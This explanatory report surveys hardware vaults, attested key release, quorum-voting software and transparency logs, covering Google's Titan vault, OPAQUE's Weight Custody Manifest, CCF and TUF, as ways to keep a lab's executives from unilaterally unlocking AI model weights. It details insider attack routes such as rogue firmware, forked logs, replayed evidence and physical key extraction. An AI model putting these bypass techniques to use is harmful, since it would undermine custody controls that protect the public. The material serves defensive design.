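Google hired NCC Group, which later examined WhatsApp's vault, to look for ways an insider could reach users' keys. *Android Cloud Backup/Restore* (Hemmel, Meltzer and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The main adversary considered was a rogue Google employee with "root in production", meaning full administrative access to the machines running the vault. The hypothetical lab's operator has the same kind of access.

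### One key in five chips

The vault protects Android phone backups. *Google Cloud Key Vault Service* (Walfish, 2018) describes a design much like Apple's. Google's chips release a random recovery key only to someone who knows the user's screen-lock PIN, and they too stop after ten wrong guesses.

The chips are Titans, security processors that Google designed. Five of them, in different data centres, form a "cohort" and share one private key. Only chips that were in the cohort when it generated the key have a copy, so nobody should be able to add a sixth later.

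As in Apple's vault, though, each of the five has the whole key. In *SafetyPin*, Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières (2020) objected that every device in such a vault is a single point of failure for millions of users. If an insider stole one, people outside the company would see only an ordinary hardware failure.

### What an update does to the chip

Most devices accept new firmware only if someone has signed it with the manufacturer's key, so their security depends on the few people who can use that key. In *Insider attack resistance*, Willden (2018) pointed out that this exposes those people to coercion and deception.

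Google did not rely on secret signing keys for its vault. The chips accepted firmware signed with development keys that, according to Hemmel and colleagues, were widely available to Google's developers. Many employees could therefore have signed a program that the chips would run. The protection came from what an update sets off:

1. The chip erases its stored secrets, including the cohort's private key, before applying the update.
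2. The update enters the firmware update log.
3. The chip receives a newly generated key, which it uses to attest the log.
4. A monitoring program checks the log from outside the chip.

Erasing the secrets protects existing users. If a rogue administrator writes firmware that allows unlimited guesses, signs it with a development key and installs it, the chip will no longer have the key to anybody's backup. Walfish compares an update to destroying the chip and fitting a new one.

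The log protects future users. The altered chip could join a new cohort and help generate a new private key, and phones would then start sending it recovery keys. But its log still lists the rogue update, which should reveal the tampering before this happens.

Hemmel and colleagues did not publish the log's format. The fresh key for each update probably stops new firmware from forging older entries, since the new firmware never had the key that attested them. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes a general method Titan chips have for protecting logs. The chip signs each message together with the next value of a counter that only goes up. If an administrator deletes message 7, the record jumps from 6 to 8, and the administrator cannot sign a replacement.

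This design still depends on keeping the key that attests the log secret. Hemmel and colleagues warned that someone who extracted it could install rogue firmware. But the key is inside a chip, and no employee needs to know it.

To fix a flaw, Google therefore has to set up new cohorts, publish their public keys and gradually move users to them. Google can keep an old cohort in "drain mode" for a while so that users can still restore their backups, and then erase it.

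Google used a gentler rule on its Pixel 2 phones, where the firmware that checks the user's password accepts an update only if someone enters that password. Willden explains that a technician can force an update without the password, but doing so wipes the secrets that decrypt the user's data.

The hypothetical lab could adapt this rule so that its vault keeps the wrapping key through an update if four of the five keyholders approve the new firmware, and erases the key otherwise. Any four keyholders include at least two outsiders, who would need to know what they were approving.

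### Rebuilding the firmware from its source code

Programmers write and review source code, but a chip runs a file of machine instructions that a build tool produces from that code. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, for example because the tool records the time, so a reviewer can't easily tell a harmless difference from a hidden addition. With a reproducible build, anyone who uses the same source and tools gets exactly the same file.

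Google built the vault's firmware this way. The auditors read the source code and built the firmware themselves. On 1 August 2018 they visited a Google data centre and chose two of the circuit cards that carry the vault's chips. A test program copied the firmware from each chip's memory, including the spare copy kept in case an update fails. The firmware on both cards matched the auditors' builds.

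A chip might supply a clean copy of the firmware while running something else. Titan chips guard against this by mixing the identity of their firmware into their internal keys at startup, according to Savagaonkar and Porter. Altered firmware therefore ends up with different keys and cannot pass for the approved version, unless someone has tampered with the part of the chip that does the mixing.

### The prober

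Google's monitoring program, the "prober", was designed to run every few minutes. It verifies each cohort's public keys and firmware update logs, and sends an alert if a chip goes offline, even briefly. If the interruption was unplanned, Google's operators can withdraw the whole cohort by sending new public keys to all Android phones.

Hemmel and colleagues praised the "always-active prober tool" in their summary, but one of their findings is titled "Prober Tool is Not Deployed". They rated it a medium risk, making it the most serious finding not marked as fixed. The logs existed in August 2018, but apparently nothing was reading them every few minutes. Google may well have deployed the prober soon afterwards.

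The prober alerts Google's own staff. This protects against a lone administrator, because colleagues would learn of the update within minutes. But Google's executives could tell those colleagues that the update was authorised.

### Four weeks, one data centre, two cards

Eight consultants worked on the audit between 9 July and 3 August 2018. They found two critical faults in the firmware. One let an attacker read the chip's internal memory, which could have exposed the secret keys. The other allowed unlimited guesses at a user's PIN. Google fixed both during the audit, and the auditors reviewed the fixes.

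Either fault could have defeated the vault even if every log entry was genuine and every build matched its source. The log identifies the program on a chip, but someone still has to read the program to find out whether it is safe.

The auditors physically inspected only two cards. Users of a test version of Android were being moved off one, and the other had not yet started serving anyone. With the firmware of the time, the auditors could vouch for a cohort only after checking every card in it. They could not do this for any cohort, because each is spread over several data centres and they visited only one. Newer firmware lets an inspector check a whole cohort through a single member, if the inspector trusts each chip's attestation key.

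The auditors did not examine the supply chain. If someone had tampered with a chip before Google first loaded the vault's firmware, that load and all later ones could be compromised. Hemmel and colleagues called this a known and accepted weakness of the first version. It is serious for a design based on a log, because a chip compromised from the start could produce a clean log indefinitely.

They also did not test physical attacks on the chip, although an operator has the chips in its own buildings and can take as long as it likes to attack them. They assumed that Google's staff were not trying to mislead them. This is reasonable when the adversary is one rogue employee, but a company's leadership could decide which rooms and machines its visitors see.

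Even a broken chip needs guarding, because it may still contain the cohort's key. Google's data centres shred old equipment, but the shredder leaves pieces so large that a chip as small as a Titan might survive. Under the planned procedure, a technician would therefore crush the chip in a hand press before shredding it.

### Going around the vault through the phone

When the vault launched, Kensinger (2018) wrote in *Google and Android have your back by protecting your backups* that nobody, including Google, could read a user's backup without the passcode. That is true only if the phone's software does what it is supposed to do, and Google writes much of that software.

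The audit excluded malicious Android updates. Google already had the keys that sign Android's code and controlled the update process, so Hemmel and colleagues considered such updates a permanent threat that the vault was not meant to guard against. As with WhatsApp's app, whoever controlled the altered software could get the data or the PIN without opening the vault.

Hemmel and colleagues also describe a subtler attack. The phone sets the number of wrong guesses the vault allows, normally ten, and altered Google software could raise it to 255. The chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN would then rise from 0.1% to about 2.6%. The log would show nothing wrong, because the chips would be running the approved firmware and applying the limit set by the phone.

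The phone also decides which chips to trust. It accepts a list of cohort keys only if its signature leads back to a root key that Google keeps offline and that several employees must use together. Each list has a sequence number, so nobody can pass off an old list as the current one. But the number would not stop Google from signing two different lists and sending one to a single person. Dauterman and colleagues proposed a shared log of the chips' public keys to prevent this, and *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) suggested something similar for Apple's vault.

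Google narrowed the gap in the phone's software eight years after the audit. *Evolving Verifiable Trust* announced a public, append-only ledger of Google's Android apps, covering production versions released after 1 May 2026. The ledger includes Google Play services, which handles the phone's communication with the vault. If Google made a special version for one person, that version would either be missing from the ledger or be publicly listed in it.

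Each entry contains the app's name, its version number and a fingerprint of the file. This is enough to show that Google published the version, but not that the version is harmless. Google does not publish the full source code of Google Play services, so outsiders can't rebuild the app as the auditors rebuilt the vault's firmware. To check a phone against the ledger, the user has to turn on a debugging mode, connect the phone to a computer and extract the app, which few people will ever do.

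Google has asked independent parties to monitor the ledger, and plans to connect it to a public network of witnesses. One entry is a test that Google added by mistake and cannot remove. Google cites it as evidence that nobody could hide a malicious entry.

### The vault since 2018

The vault is still in use. Code from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes a root certificate for the vault that is valid until May 2038. The code also shows that Chrome downloads the vault's public keys from the web address that Mayrhofer (2019), then Android's director of platform security, gave in *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem*.

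The vault now protects credentials in Google's password manager as well as backups. Users can set a recovery PIN, and Chrome sends an encrypted fingerprint of the PIN to the vault. Chrome refreshes this entry every 30 days using the current list of vault keys. This refresh lets Google move active users to new chips within about a month, which makes legitimate repairs easier, but it would spread a false list just as quickly.

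Google does not appear to have published the firmware update logs or a newer audit of the vault. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the chips still accept widely available development keys, or whether the prober is running.

NCC Group returned in 2025 to review Private AI Compute, a Google service that runs AI models in the cloud on data from people's phones. That review (NCC Group, 2025) also covered attestation and a log, but its coverage of some components was limited. The service is meant to keep users' data private and does not affect who can unlock the models' weights.

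### What outside keyholders would have to inspect

In the 2019 talk, Mayrhofer called auditability "a key defense against insider attacks". If the hypothetical lab copied Google's design, its three outsiders could inspect several things.

| What the outsiders inspect | What they could otherwise miss |
|---|---|
| The first loading of firmware onto each chip | A chip that someone altered before its log began |
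| The source code of each version in the log, and their own build of it | A properly logged version with a hidden way to release the key |
| The log of every chip that has the wrapping key | One altered chip among five |
| A fresh answer from each chip, every few minutes | An old log that the operator replays, or a chip that spent a day elsewhere |
| The crushed remains of retired chips | A chip that the operator reported broken and kept |
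| The software on the machines that receive the data key | A copy of the key made after the vault released it |

The university could obtain fresh answers by running its own prober. Google's vault can send a chip a random challenge that only that chip can decrypt. If the university chose the challenge, the lab could delay the answer or cut the connection but could not fake the answer without the chip's secret key.

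The lab's vault could also require proof that a request is in a log held by the university before releasing the data key. In Dauterman and colleagues' design, a chip helps to recover a backup only after receiving proof that the attempt is in a log, which third parties can monitor. Such a check need not be slow or expensive. In a test with 100 devices costing $20 each, a recovery took 1.01 seconds.

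Erasing keys on every update also gives the outsiders time to react. An operator who installs rogue firmware gets a chip with no keys, which becomes dangerous only when somebody gives it one. That could happen at the next legitimate unlocking, so the outsiders would need to check every chip's log before they approve an unlocking.

The machines that receive the data key would be the hardest to check, because the lab owns them all. The outsiders would know what software those machines run only if the hardware could prove it.

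## Releasing weights only to approved machines: the Weight Custody Manifest and secure weight modules

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside isolated areas of processors, published a way for a machine to prove what software it is running before it receives a model's key. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that OPAQUE had in mind customers who insist on running an AI developer's best models on infrastructure they control, perhaps in a cloud confined to their own country. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

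OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a signed document that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them, including the acceptable versions of the serving software (the program that runs the model and answers requests). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The specification is open but has not reached version 1.0.

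### One key release

Suppose the hypothetical lab starts a new server and wants to load a model whose encrypted weights are already on the server's disks. A service called a key broker decides whether the server gets the key.

1. The server asks the broker for a challenge, a fresh value that works only once.
2. The server's software creates a temporary pair of keys inside the isolated area and keeps the private half there.
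3. The processor signs a statement that covers the challenge, the temporary public key and a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software it is running. If the policy requires it, the graphics chip provides signed evidence too.
4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, including whether anyone has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is fresh and the measurement is on the manifest's list.
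5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server. Otherwise it sends no key.

The challenge prevents the operator from reusing old evidence, produced when the server may have been running different software. The temporary key protects against an operator who uses an unapproved computer to relay messages between the server and the broker. The broker would accept the evidence because it is genuine, but only the approved server could decrypt the reply.

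In the commercial key services, an executive with permission to decrypt can usually do so from any program. Under WCM, the permission belongs to a particular program on a particular machine, and no employee needs to receive the key.

### Who can change the policy

The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the broker, both sign the manifest. Because anyone could create two signing keys and use them to sign a permissive policy, someone must also specify in advance which manifest the broker uses, by "pinning" that manifest's identity in the broker's configuration.

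To change the policy, the builder and the custodian have to sign a new manifest, and then an administrator has to pin it. The administrator also configures which chip makers' certificates the broker trusts. If the lab's infrastructure team runs the broker, it can change both the pinned manifest and the trusted certificates. The team may be able to get the model key without changing either, because a broker that can send out the key must hold it or be able to unwrap it.

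Access can also end without a new manifest. The broker checks for revocations before each release, and the serving software has to renew its authorisation at a set interval. If the authorisation lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Whoever runs the broker could presumably end access by refusing renewals. With a one-hour interval, a university acting as custodian could stop a model within an hour of noticing a problem. By contrast, keyholders who withhold the periodic refresh from Google's single-tenant Cloud HSM may have to wait two years for access to end.

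The renewal rule needs a trustworthy clock. In the Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique leaves it to the people deploying the system to supply one. If the server takes its time from a machine that the lab administers, the operator can extend a one-hour period indefinitely by changing that machine's clock. Siddique also warns that a program can record a key as wiped while the key remains in memory.

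The lab could require more than two approvals by splitting the custodian's signing key among the three outsiders, so that two of them must cooperate to sign a manifest. As at Multichain, a joint signature would not show which of them had signed, so the outsiders would need to keep their own signed records. A policy signed by a fixed quorum of named keyholders would show more clearly who had signed.

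### When the builder's leadership is the risk

Siddique told Pogorelec that WCM "protects the model from the customer". The design assumes that the builder wants the weights to stay secret, since it is the party with something to lose. In the hypothetical lab, however, the arrangement has to restrain the executives who direct the builder. The lab is also its own customer, because it operates the servers.

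| Task | Sale to a customer | Lab acting alone | Lab with outside custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the serving software | Builder and custodian | Lab | Lab proposes, outsiders review |
| Run the broker | Custodian | Lab | Outsiders |
| Operate the servers | Customer | Lab | Lab or a hosting company |
| Keep a readable original | Builder | Lab | Nobody, once encryption is complete |

If the lab acts alone, the manifest's two signatures amount to an internal quorum, with the weakness already described.

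Moving the broker to outsiders helps a lot, but the lab's executives could still bypass the manifest by using the unencrypted training files. The lab would also normally create the model key, and could save a copy before handing it over. To prevent both, the outsiders' broker could generate the key and release it to an attested program that encrypts the weights and deletes the original files. Somebody would still have to verify that no other copy left the training machines.

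The model also changes. Developers save intermediate versions during training and later adjust the finished model for particular tasks. A manifest identifies one set of weights. A version saved the day before has a different fingerprint, though it may be nearly as capable. OPAQUE's test suite covers the "lineage" of derived models, but a manifest cannot restrict a version that nobody has encrypted.

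The outsiders would also have to examine the serving software because, as Siddique points out, an approved version that can export weights can still do so after attestation. A builder worried about its customers has good reason to leave out an export function, but the lab's executives might have a reason to include one, perhaps for making backups.

Serving software is harder to review than the firmware of Google's vault because developers keep changing it to support new models and make them faster. If the lab released a version every week, the outsiders would have 52 reviews a year, some of them urgent because the version in use had a fault. They could focus on the parts that handle the key and send data out of the isolated area, but they could not ignore the rest, because the code that does the model's arithmetic can also read the weights.

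Old approvals can be as troublesome as old key shares. Suppose version 12 of the software has a flaw that leaks weights and version 13 fixes it. If the manifest lists both, the operator can still start version 12 and receive the key. The outsiders have to remove version 12 from the manifest and make sure the broker rejects the earlier manifest.

Whoever owns a single outside broker could decrypt the weights if they ever obtained the encrypted file, so the lab might reasonably refuse to give one university that power. In OPAQUE's public example, one broker releases the whole key, but the lab could extend the design so that each of the five keyholders runs a broker with one key share. Each broker would make its own checks and encrypt its share for the same server, and any three shares would be enough to recover the key inside the isolated area.

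The executives control two brokers but would still need a share from an outsider's broker. They could alter their own brokers to release shares to any program, but an honest outsider's broker would release its share only to approved software. An outsider who carelessly agreed to an unlocking would therefore not give the executives a readable key, though one who colluded with them still could.

### What OPAQUE has tested

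The public test suite has 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. Siddique ran them on OPAQUE's reference code, which passed them all. He calls this a self-test, not independent certification. The checks use synthetic evidence, with test certificates instead of a chip maker's, and they leave out the cryptographic verification of graphics chips.

Siddique also ran a smaller public example with a placeholder key. The program presented the approved measurement and received the key. It then presented a different measurement, as a modified server would, and the broker refused to release the key because that measurement was not on the accepted list. According to Pogorelec, the broker and server in this example both run in one ordinary Python process. The example therefore shows that the decision rule works as written, but because it uses no isolated memory, it cannot show whether an operator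 could read the key.

OPAQUE says it has also carried out the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 chip and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files, which should help outsiders confirm that the published package corresponds to its source code. The hardware runs are better evidence that the protocol can work with genuine chips than the 91 checks are. But the vendor did them itself, and completing the exchange is much easier than withstanding an operator who is trying to defeat it. An AI lab would have to repeat the tests on the machines it planned to use.

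OPAQUE had a commercial reason to promote the format, because every builder that adopted it would need the kind of technology the company sold. Its position changed in October 2026. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic would bring in OPAQUE's technology and teams to make AI agents' work more secure. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) called the deal an acquisition. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) described a narrower deal, in which Anthropic was taking in the team while OPAQUE moved to close its business.

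Whatever the legal form, a model builder now has a direct interest in this work. That could speed up adoption of attested key release, but it also makes the format's designers less likely to prioritize restraining a builder's executives unless outsiders ask them to.

### An operator who owns the building

Attestation relies on a secret signing key inside each processor. The broker receives only a signature, and as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the chip or from someone who had extracted the chip's key. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on server processors. OPAQUE acknowledges such research and does not present the problem as solved.

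For an ordinary cloud customer, such attacks may be a tolerable risk, because an attacker has to get into a guarded building and work on a machine without a technician noticing. The lab's operator already controls the building, the guards and the technicians. It can take a server out of service for a month and record the reason as maintenance. If the attempt ruins the server, the lab can buy another. The executives may not know how to carry out such an attack, but they can hire specialists.

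They would also need to extract a key from only one processor. If the lab has 10,000 servers and the broker accepts any genuine processor of an approved type, that key is enough to obtain the model key, however secure the other 9,999 servers are. The chip maker can revoke a compromised processor's certificate, and the broker would then reject the processor, but the chip maker first has to learn about the compromise, and the executives would have no reason to report it.

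The outsiders could reduce this risk by making the broker accept only individual processors they had enrolled themselves. They could treat a server that went offline without notice as untrusted, much as Google planned to do with a chip in its vault, and require a fresh inspection before it received a key again. An attestation statement does not by itself show which room a device is in or who is standing beside it, so cameras and sensors in the server room could report to the university instead of the lab's security team.

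A stronger arrangement would keep the servers in a building run by a hosting company instead of the lab. The hosting company would have no authority over the manifest, and the lab would have a vote on it but could not reach the machines unsupervised. To attack the machines physically, the executives would have to get the hosting company's help or deceive its staff. Preferably, the host would not be a cloud company that develops AI itself.

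Moving would be expensive for a lab that has already built its own data centres. If a lab can't realistically move, outsiders should treat attestation as good protection against remote administration but weaker protection against a leadership with time and physical access.

### A sealed device for the weights

Engineers could instead build hardware to resist tampering by its owner. A secure weight module would be a sealed device that stores the weights and runs the model inside. It would take in prompts and return answers, but the weights, like a key in an HSM, would have no approved way out.

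*AI Security Priorities* ranks the module eighth among the ten most important priorities for AI security, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Confidential computing, which includes attested isolated areas on processors, ranks fourth. The module is not in the top six of a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness, which is unsurprising because somebody would have to design it almost from scratch. The module's heading in the list is "tamper-proof", but the description below it uses "tamper-resistant", which is a more believable aim.

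Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the security firm formerly named Pattern Labs. They disclose that several recommendations match services the firm sells, such as security assessments and audits. They do not list the module among those recommendations, so this conflict of interest probably matters less for the module than for the paper's advice on auditing.

The size of the weights makes the device very different from an HSM. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would fill 25 of them and leave no room for users' requests. The sealed device would therefore be closer in size to a cabinet than a card. Each chip can draw about 700 watts, so the device would have to shed at least 17.5 kilowatts of heat without leaving an opening through which someone could reach the chips. Newer chips have more memory, so each module would need fewer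 of them, but a lab with many users would still need many modules.

Sealing the weights also does not restrict who uses the model. An executive who wants to use it without safeguards for a month could send prompts to a module whose software lets the operator turn them off. The module would have to enforce rules about permitted uses as well as protect the weights. For the most dangerous uses, it could require the same outside approvals as unlocking the weights.

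### Loading, updating and backing up a module

The safest way to deliver weights to a module would be for an attested program on the training machines to encrypt them with the module's public key, so that whoever carried the file could not read it. The outsiders would then need to know that the key belongs to a real module and not to an ordinary server. They could watch the manufacturer generate the key, as Cloudflare might do for Meta's vaults, or rely on a certificate from the manufacturer. A certificate is more practical for a thousand modules, but it lets the manufacturer certify a fake module.

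If the manufacturer sealed a module's software permanently, as Apple did, nobody could update it to repair a faulty safeguard. The module could instead erase the weights at each update, as Google's chips erase their keys, and receive them again only after the outsiders had checked the new software. Reloading would take about half an hour per module, which would be a considerable inconvenience with a thousand modules.

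The lab's vault could let four of the five keyholders approve an update without erasure. That would be quicker, but a mistake in their review would expose the weights already inside. Erasure gives the outsiders another chance to stop the release before any weights reach the new software.

Chips will also fail. If the lab's technicians can repair a module and return it to service, they have a legitimate reason to open it and a chance to tamper with it. The manufacturer could build in spare chips and have the module erase itself when anyone opens it. An outsider could then witness the destruction of the broken parts, as Google planned for its retired vault chips.

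The value of secure weight modules depends on how the weights are backed up. A lab that has spent heavily on training a model will not accept having only one copy, which a fire could destroy. An unencrypted backup would make the modules pointless, and an encrypted one would return the hypothetical lab to relying on five keyholders, with three needed to decrypt it.

The modules could instead back each other up. Two modules in different cities would hold the same weights, and if one were destroyed, the other could encrypt the weights directly for a replacement. No person would ever have a readable copy, but the surviving module would need a rule for recognising a legitimate replacement. If the lab's administrators could approve a replacement by themselves, they could present their own device and receive the weights. The rule should therefore require approval from at least two outsiders who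 have inspected the replacement, and the modules would have to enforce it from the day they first receive the weights.

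## Voting on changes and publishing them: Microsoft's CCF, The Update Framework and public logs

Several safeguards suggested so far for the hypothetical lab need software that counts the outsiders' votes on a change and applies the result even if the operator objects. Microsoft built such software, called CCF, for organisations that want to share a service without trusting one another or the company that hosts it. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of financial institutions that jointly manage a banking application. CCF is open source, and Microsoft uses it in its own cloud products.

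### Operators run the machines and members vote

In CCF, operators start and repair the machines, called nodes. Members vote on who else may join, which nodes may take part and what software the nodes run. The nodes work inside isolated areas of their processors and keep a shared ledger, an append-only record that the operators store on ordinary disks. Howard and colleagues assume that the operators may be dishonest, and so may any single member, but they trust the processors, the manufacturer and the code inside the isolated areas.

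A short program called the constitution contains the voting rules. By default, a proposal passes once more than half the members vote for it, which means three of the lab's five keyholders. The lab could store its wrapping key in CCF and write an application that unwraps a data key only after three approvals.

According to Microsoft's *Governance*, operators who are not members can propose a new node but cannot put it into service or update the software. This suits the lab's outsiders, but every urgent security patch has to wait for a vote. Microsoft also supplies a constitution with an "operating member", who can approve new software alone, but warns that such an update could let the operator bypass the constitution's other restrictions. An outsider thinking of joining should check for this clause before asking about the threshold.

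### Adding a member

Suppose the lab wants a second university as a sixth member. Microsoft's *Adding New Members* sets out the procedure:

1. The university creates one pair of keys for signing votes and another for receiving a recovery share, and gives the members the public halves.
2. A member signs and submits a proposal to add the university.
3. The members sign their votes. Once three are in favour, the nodes register the university.
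4. The university asks for a digest, or fingerprint, of the service's current state. By signing it, the university confirms that it is satisfied with, for example, the constitution and the list of nodes.
5. The university can now vote, and it receives its recovery share.

The signed digest gives a newcomer a reason to inspect the arrangement before joining it. It also leaves evidence of what the newcomer accepted.

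The ledger stores every proposal and vote, signed by the member who submitted it. It also lists the members, the constitution and the software versions that nodes may run. CCF leaves this part of the ledger unencrypted, so a keyholder with a copy can see who voted for a change without asking the lab. Multichain's joint signatures, by contrast, did not show who had agreed to a withdrawal.

With Google's single-tenant Cloud HSM, the executives need the audit firm's help only to add one insider. CCF's default majority grows with the membership, so three insiders among six members would still be one vote short. But a proposal can contain several actions, so the executives and the audit firm could add two insiders at once, giving insiders four of seven votes. The same three members could also replace the constitution. The lab's constitution should therefore require votes from at least two outsiders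 to change the members, the software or the constitution.

An unlocking could still go unrecorded, because CCF does not write read-only requests to the ledger, and handing over a stored key is a read. The lab's application would have to write an entry for every release, then withhold the key until a majority of nodes have copied both the entry and a later signature over the ledger. A node normally answers a request before the other nodes have copied the entry, and if that node then fails, the entry can be lost.

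### Recovering from a failure

A CCF service with five nodes stops working if three of them fail. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* assigns the first half of the recovery to the operators. They start new nodes from a surviving copy of the ledger, but these nodes can read only its unencrypted part. The new service's identity is a new certificate, which every user needs. A counter records how many recoveries have taken place.

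The members then complete the recovery, according to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*. They vote on a proposal that names both the old identity and the new one, so their approval applies only to that replacement. Once enough members submit their recovery shares, the nodes can rebuild the key to the encrypted part. ICANN's staff could complete an emergency ceremony alone, but CCF's operators can only start a recovery and need the members to finish it.

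The number of shares required is separate from the number of votes required. According to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, the required number of shares starts at the total number of members unless the operators choose another value, and the members can later vote to set it as low as one.

This setting may matter more to the lab than the voting rules. The nodes enforce the votes, but members with enough recovery shares could recover the key by calculation alone, without the nodes. The encrypted key and the members' encrypted shares are both in the ledger, which is stored on the operators' disks. Recovering the key this way would add no entry to the ledger. If the lab required four of five shares, the executives would need two outsiders to help them do it.

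When the members vote to replace the ledger key, the nodes encrypt the old key under the new one and store it in the ledger. Microsoft explains that members can then recover the entire history with only their latest shares. This makes it easier to recover from a fire, but anyone who gathers enough current shares can also read every key the lab has ever stored in the service, including those stored before the re-keying.

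Microsoft warns that a malicious operator could also shorten the record during recovery by starting the new service from an early part of the ledger and leaving out later entries. Suppose entry 812 records a suspicious unlocking, and the operator reports that the failure destroyed everything after entry 811. CCF issues receipts, signed proofs that an entry was in the ledger, which anyone can check offline. If the agency had saved the receipt for entry 812, it could prove that the entry was missing. The outsiders should collect receipts as entries appear, because they may not be able to get them after a failure.

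### Fixing the quorum in the program

CCF's members can vote to change almost anything, including how they vote. The Oasis blockchain platform instead fixes the quorum in its key manager's code. The key manager follows a policy that lists which programs may obtain private keys and which may copy the master secret. According to Oasis' *Key Manager*, the code lists the authorised keys and sets how many of them must sign a policy before the key manager accepts it.

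To change the signers, the developers must produce a new version of the key manager, and the old signers must then approve a policy that lets it copy the master secret. An outsider can read the quorum rule in the source code and use attestation to check which version is running.

Replacing one retired keyholder requires a new software release, which the policy identifies only by its fingerprint. Signers who don't read the code could therefore hand the master secret to a version that has one signer and a threshold of one.

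### Approval by the old quorum and the new

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, lists the trusted keys and the number of signatures required (the threshold) in a short, human-readable signed file called the "root" file. A new version of this file must meet the old version's threshold with keys from the old list, and its own threshold with keys from the new list. If the threshold rises from two to three, for example, the new version needs signatures from at least two keys on the old list and three on the new one.

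Suppose the lab's vault follows this rule. Version 1 lists the two executives, the audit firm, the university and the agency, with a threshold of three.

| Proposed version 2 | Who signs | Old quorum | New quorum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of two | Both executives | 2 of the 3 needed | Met | Rejected |
| An insider in the audit firm's place | Both executives and the insider | 2 of the 3 needed | Met | Rejected |
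| Threshold of four | Both executives and the audit firm | Met | 3 of the 4 needed | Rejected |
| Threshold of two | Both executives and the audit firm | Met | Met | Accepted |
| The executives and three more insiders | Both executives, the audit firm and one new insider | Met | Met | Accepted |

The old quorum stops the executives from changing the list alone. The new quorum mainly prevents accidents, such as a list of keys that nobody can use. Neither quorum protects the list if one outsider sides with the executives.

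TUF allows a different threshold for each task, so the lab could require three signatures to unlock the weights and four to change the list. The executives would then need two outsiders to sign any change to it. However, if two keyholders became unreachable, the others could not replace them.

One signature can count toward both quorums. Suppose the lab replaced only the audit firm. The university, the agency and one executive could then approve the new list without the new firm's signature. The lab should require that signature anyway, as CCF does, because doing so would reveal a mistyped key or a firm that had never agreed to take part.

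Each device moves through the versions of the key list one at a time and stores the latest. Once the vault has accepted version 2, the keys in version 1 cannot authorise version 3 unless they are also in version 2. Old key shares, by contrast, keep working indefinitely. If the operator restored the vault from a backup made under version 1, however, it would accept the old keyholders' signatures again. A new vault has no earlier version to check against, so TUF requires the first list to come with the software. The outsiders would have to see that list installed.

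TUF doesn't stop the operator from wrapping the data key a second time, installing vault software that ignores the list, or withholding a genuine update. Suppose the three outsiders sign a version of the list that removes an executive, which satisfies both quorums. If the operator never delivers it, the vault still trusts that executive. TUF limits such a delay by giving each version an expiry date, after which the device stops updating and reports a possible attack. With a 90-day expiry, the executive could keep a vote for at most 90 more days, but only if the vault has a reliable clock and refuses to unlock anything under an expired list.

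Outside AI, the open-source software-signing project Sigstore already uses TUF with five keyholders, three of whom must by default sign a new root file, according to Sigstore's documentation. Sigstore chose the keyholders from different companies and regions. They were to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream, according to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021).

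### A log with eight entries

Signatures show who approved a change, but the outsiders also need to know that they have seen every change. A transparency log is a public record that lets people check this without keeping a complete copy or trusting its operator. CCF's ledger and the public logs of website certificates both use a tree of hashes, or fingerprints. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) defined two kinds of proof for such trees.

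Take a log with eight entries. The log's software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs:

- h1 and h2 give h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
- h12 and h34 give h1234, while h56 and h78 give h5678.
- h1234 and h5678 give the root, a single fingerprint of the whole log.

Suppose entry 5 records that the lab's operator lowered the threshold to two at 2:00 a.m. on Monday, and entry 6 records that the operator raised it again an hour later. To check that entry 5 is in the log, the university computes its hash, h5, and receives an inclusion proof made up of three other hashes, h6, h78 and h1234. It combines h5 with h6 to get h56, then h56 with h78 to get h5678, and then h5678 with h1234 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. The proof grows slowly with the log, and proving that one entry is in a log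 of a million takes only 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. Suppose the university saved the root when the log had six entries, computed from h1234 and h56. Two entries later, the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The first two hashes must reproduce the saved root, and all three must reproduce the new one. If the operator had deleted or reworded entry 5, h56 would be different, and the university could not reproduce both roots from the same hashes.

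Both checks would succeed even if entry 7 lowered the threshold to one. Somebody still has to read the new entries and understand them.

Checking has been difficult on the web, where browsers handle certificates from huge logs and can't delay every page to verify them. agwa.name (2018), a programmer's blog, called it "a rather elusive problem in practice". The lab's outsiders would have an easier job because they would have perhaps a few dozen entries a month to check and no page loads to delay.

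### Different logs for different people

An operator can cheat without rewriting any entries by keeping two logs. Suppose both logs have the same first six entries, but entry 7 is a routine inspection in the log shown to the university and lowers the threshold to two in the log shown to the vault. Both logs are consistent with the root that the university saved, so a consistency proof alone won't reveal the deception.

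The university could discover it by comparing its latest root with the vault's. But the vault is in the lab's building, and the operator controls the connection.

Independent witnesses solve most of this problem. A witness is a server that stores the latest root it has signed for each log. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, when a log submits a new root, the witness checks the log's signature, confirms that the consistency proof starts from the stored root, saves the new root and returns a dated signature, called a cosignature.

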